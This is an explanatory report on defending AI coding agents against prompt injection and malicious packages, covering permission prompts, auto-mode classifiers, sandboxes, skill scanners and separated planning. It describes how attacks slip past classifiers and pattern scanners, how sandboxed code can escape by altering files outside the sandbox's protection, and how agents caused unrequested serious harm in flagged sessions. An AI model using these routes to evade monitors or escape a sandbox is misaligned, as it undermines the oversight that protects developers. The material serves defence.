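An Anthropic engineering post reports that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the longer plans that Claude Code asked them to review. They may read plans more carefully, or find more in them to change.

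Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and that 62% of users had at some point turned off the checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

An Anthropic-funded study provides more direct evidence that people miss dangerous requests. A research company had 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

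Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which uses a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) to check what the agent is about to do. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding a tired human reviewer to the automatic check would have made very little difference.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its product works. Still, the gap is so large that somewhat more careful testers would probably not have closed it.

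Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These results are harder to interpret than Anthropic's others because a model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they were doing.

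Two outside companies have tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none worked against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts worked with the checks turned off, so the classifier could add little protection in that test.

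OpenAI offers a similar automatic reviewer, which examines only actions that would otherwise need approval, such as leaving the sandbox. In the Trajectory Labs test, 5.83% of the injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with this reviewer, compared with 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the current rate may be lower.

These reviewers, like a person answering approval prompts, judge only the actions an agent proposes, so they can't restrict a malicious package once it is running.

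Sandboxes can also reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent doesn't need to ask before taking actions within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic reports 84% fewer prompts after it introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, though this figure doesn't measure attacks. Fewer prompts may help people read the remaining ones more carefully, but Anthropic hasn't shown this.

### Settings and instruction files

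Malware in a sandbox can try to escape by changing a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run. Codex's default sandbox makes the project's .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only. This prevents a sandboxed package from adding a malicious Git hook to .git or changing the project's Codex settings.

The list doesn't include the settings folder for Visual Studio Code or the project's AGENTS.md file. A package could change these during setup and wait for the developer to open the project outside the sandbox, much as Miasma's files did. A malicious extension running with the developer's normal rights could change even the protected folders.

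An agent also has to ignore a project's settings until the user decides to trust the project. Check Point found that Claude Code did not always do this. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now waits for the user's decision before it processes these settings.

Many agents save useful notes about a project in an instruction file for later sessions, and a prompt injection in those notes can return every time the agent starts. Making the file read-only stops the agent from changing it, but the developer then has to add any useful notes by hand.

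### Screening skills before installation

A malicious skill is easier to deal with before the agent has read it. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that checks skills in two stages. It first searches a skill's text for 530 suspicious patterns, such as commands that read a cloud password file. If it finds any, it sends the matching passages to a language model, which decides whether the skill is dangerous. If it finds none, it allows the skill without further checks.

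SkillGate was tested on 1,500 real skills that were treated as harmless and 150 malicious ones written for the benchmark. It caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, or about 17. ClawVet, an existing scanner, caught 89.3% but also flagged half of the harmless skills, and few developers would keep using a tool with so many false alarms.

How useful an alert is depends on how common malicious skills are. If 12% of skills were malicious, as Koi found on ClawHub, SkillGate would catch about 92 and miss 28 in every 1,000 skills checked, with 10 false alarms. If only 1% were malicious, then with the same detection and false-alarm rates it would catch about 8, miss 2 and raise 11 false alarms, so more than half of its alerts would be wrong.

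Real attackers may also be harder to catch. The malicious skills in the test were not taken from actual attacks, and the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about SkillGate. An attacker who knew SkillGate's patterns could try to write a skill that matched none of them, and such a skill would never reach the language model. The pattern search alone missed 15 of the 150 malicious skills.

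A scanner that uses a language model can itself be attacked through prompt injections in the files it inspects. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the Chinese company Tencent that treats those files as untrusted for this reason.

SkillGate checks content from MCP servers, and it checks skills when someone installs them with a common command. A skill that arrives inside a copied repository would probably bypass both checks. SkillGate also doesn't limit a malicious program that is already running.

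### Planning before the agent looks at the screen

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a design that keeps a computer-use agent from taking new instructions from hostile text on the screen. One model writes a complete plan from the user's request without seeing the screen. A second model looks at the screen and answers the questions in the plan, but it can't add steps.

For example, a plan to look up a weather forecast might include a check for a cookie notice. If the second model detects one, the program follows the plan's steps for closing it; otherwise it moves on to the search box. An instruction on the web page to email the user's files would have no effect, because the plan contains no step for sending email.

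The plan has to cover many situations that may never occur. In the tests, plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 points where the program could branch to different steps. This design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

The protection also made the agent less successful. The researchers took 109 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in one attempt without protection. With protection, Claude completed 28.4% of them in one attempt and 56.9% within five. Some of the loss may be due to chance, since an unprotected agent might not complete all 109 tasks again. But the five-attempt figure is a high estimate for real use, because a failed attempt on a real desktop might already have changed a file or sent a message.

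An attacker can still influence which part of the plan the agent follows. In one experiment, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its plan included closing cookie notices. The click opened a website the attacker controlled. One additional check caught this trick in only 6 of 10 tests and raised false alarms on 4 of 17 ordinary tasks. Another caught it in 5 of 10 tests and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17 tasks.

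The design also can't ensure that the information on the screen is true, so a false account number on an invoice could still lead to a payment to the attacker. Separated planning limits which actions the agent can choose, but not the code that those actions start, so if the plan includes installing a project, a malicious dependency will run just as it would with any other agent.

### Setting up an unfamiliar project

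Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to set up a Python project from the internet and run its tests. One of the project's dependencies contains malware that runs when the tests import it. The developer's laptop holds SSH keys, a cloud key and a publishing token. The tests need sample data from the company's cloud storage.

Each row of the table adds a protection to the previous one.

| Setup | What can the malware steal or change? | What does the developer give up? |
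|---|---|---|
| Full user rights | Every file and key the developer can use, other projects, and startup settings | Nothing |
| A separate virtual machine with only the project and an ordinary storage key | The project, and everything the storage key opens | Existing logins, tools and local databases |
| Network access only to the package registry and company storage | The same material, but it can leave only through permitted sites | Free access to documentation and other services |
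| A one-hour key that can only read the sample data | The project, and the sample data while the key works | Long runs without a new key, and the ability to upload results |

With full user rights, the malware can copy every key within seconds and set itself to restart later. The developer then has to replace the keys, check other projects for changes and probably rebuild the laptop. If the attacker uses the publishing token before it is replaced, the malware may also reach people who install the developer's packages.

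In the virtual machine, the malware finds none of the laptop's keys. But it can still send out the project's code and the storage key, and that key might open all of the company's stored files. An ordinary sandbox on the laptop would give the same protection only if the developer had also made the personal keys unreadable.

Network restrictions make it harder to get the stolen data out. The developer can remove the package registry from the list of permitted sites once installation is finished, since the tests no longer need it. Data could still leave through the storage service, because the attacker may have an account with the same provider. The filter should therefore allow only the company's own storage area rather than the provider's whole website.

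The one-hour key limits the damage if the malware sends data out anyway. If the malware steals the key ten minutes after the company issues it, the attacker has 50 minutes to use it. A program could copy the sample data in that time if the storage service accepts the key from other computers. A criminal who buys the key a week later can't use it, whereas GitGuardian found many leaked keys that still worked after more than three years. But if the malware is still running when the developer renews the key, it can steal the new one.

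The project's own files are exposed in all four setups. The malware could add a startup task for Visual Studio Code, then run with the developer's full rights when someone opens the project on the laptop. The developer should delete the virtual machine after the tests and copy back only reviewed changes. A release delay might have kept a newly poisoned package out.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", since the user has to configure each new capability. This is usually little work for an unfamiliar project, because the agent doesn't yet need the developer's accounts. The work increases once the agent has to upload code, use a private package registry or test against a company database. Any malware in the project can also use the access that the user grants for these tasks.
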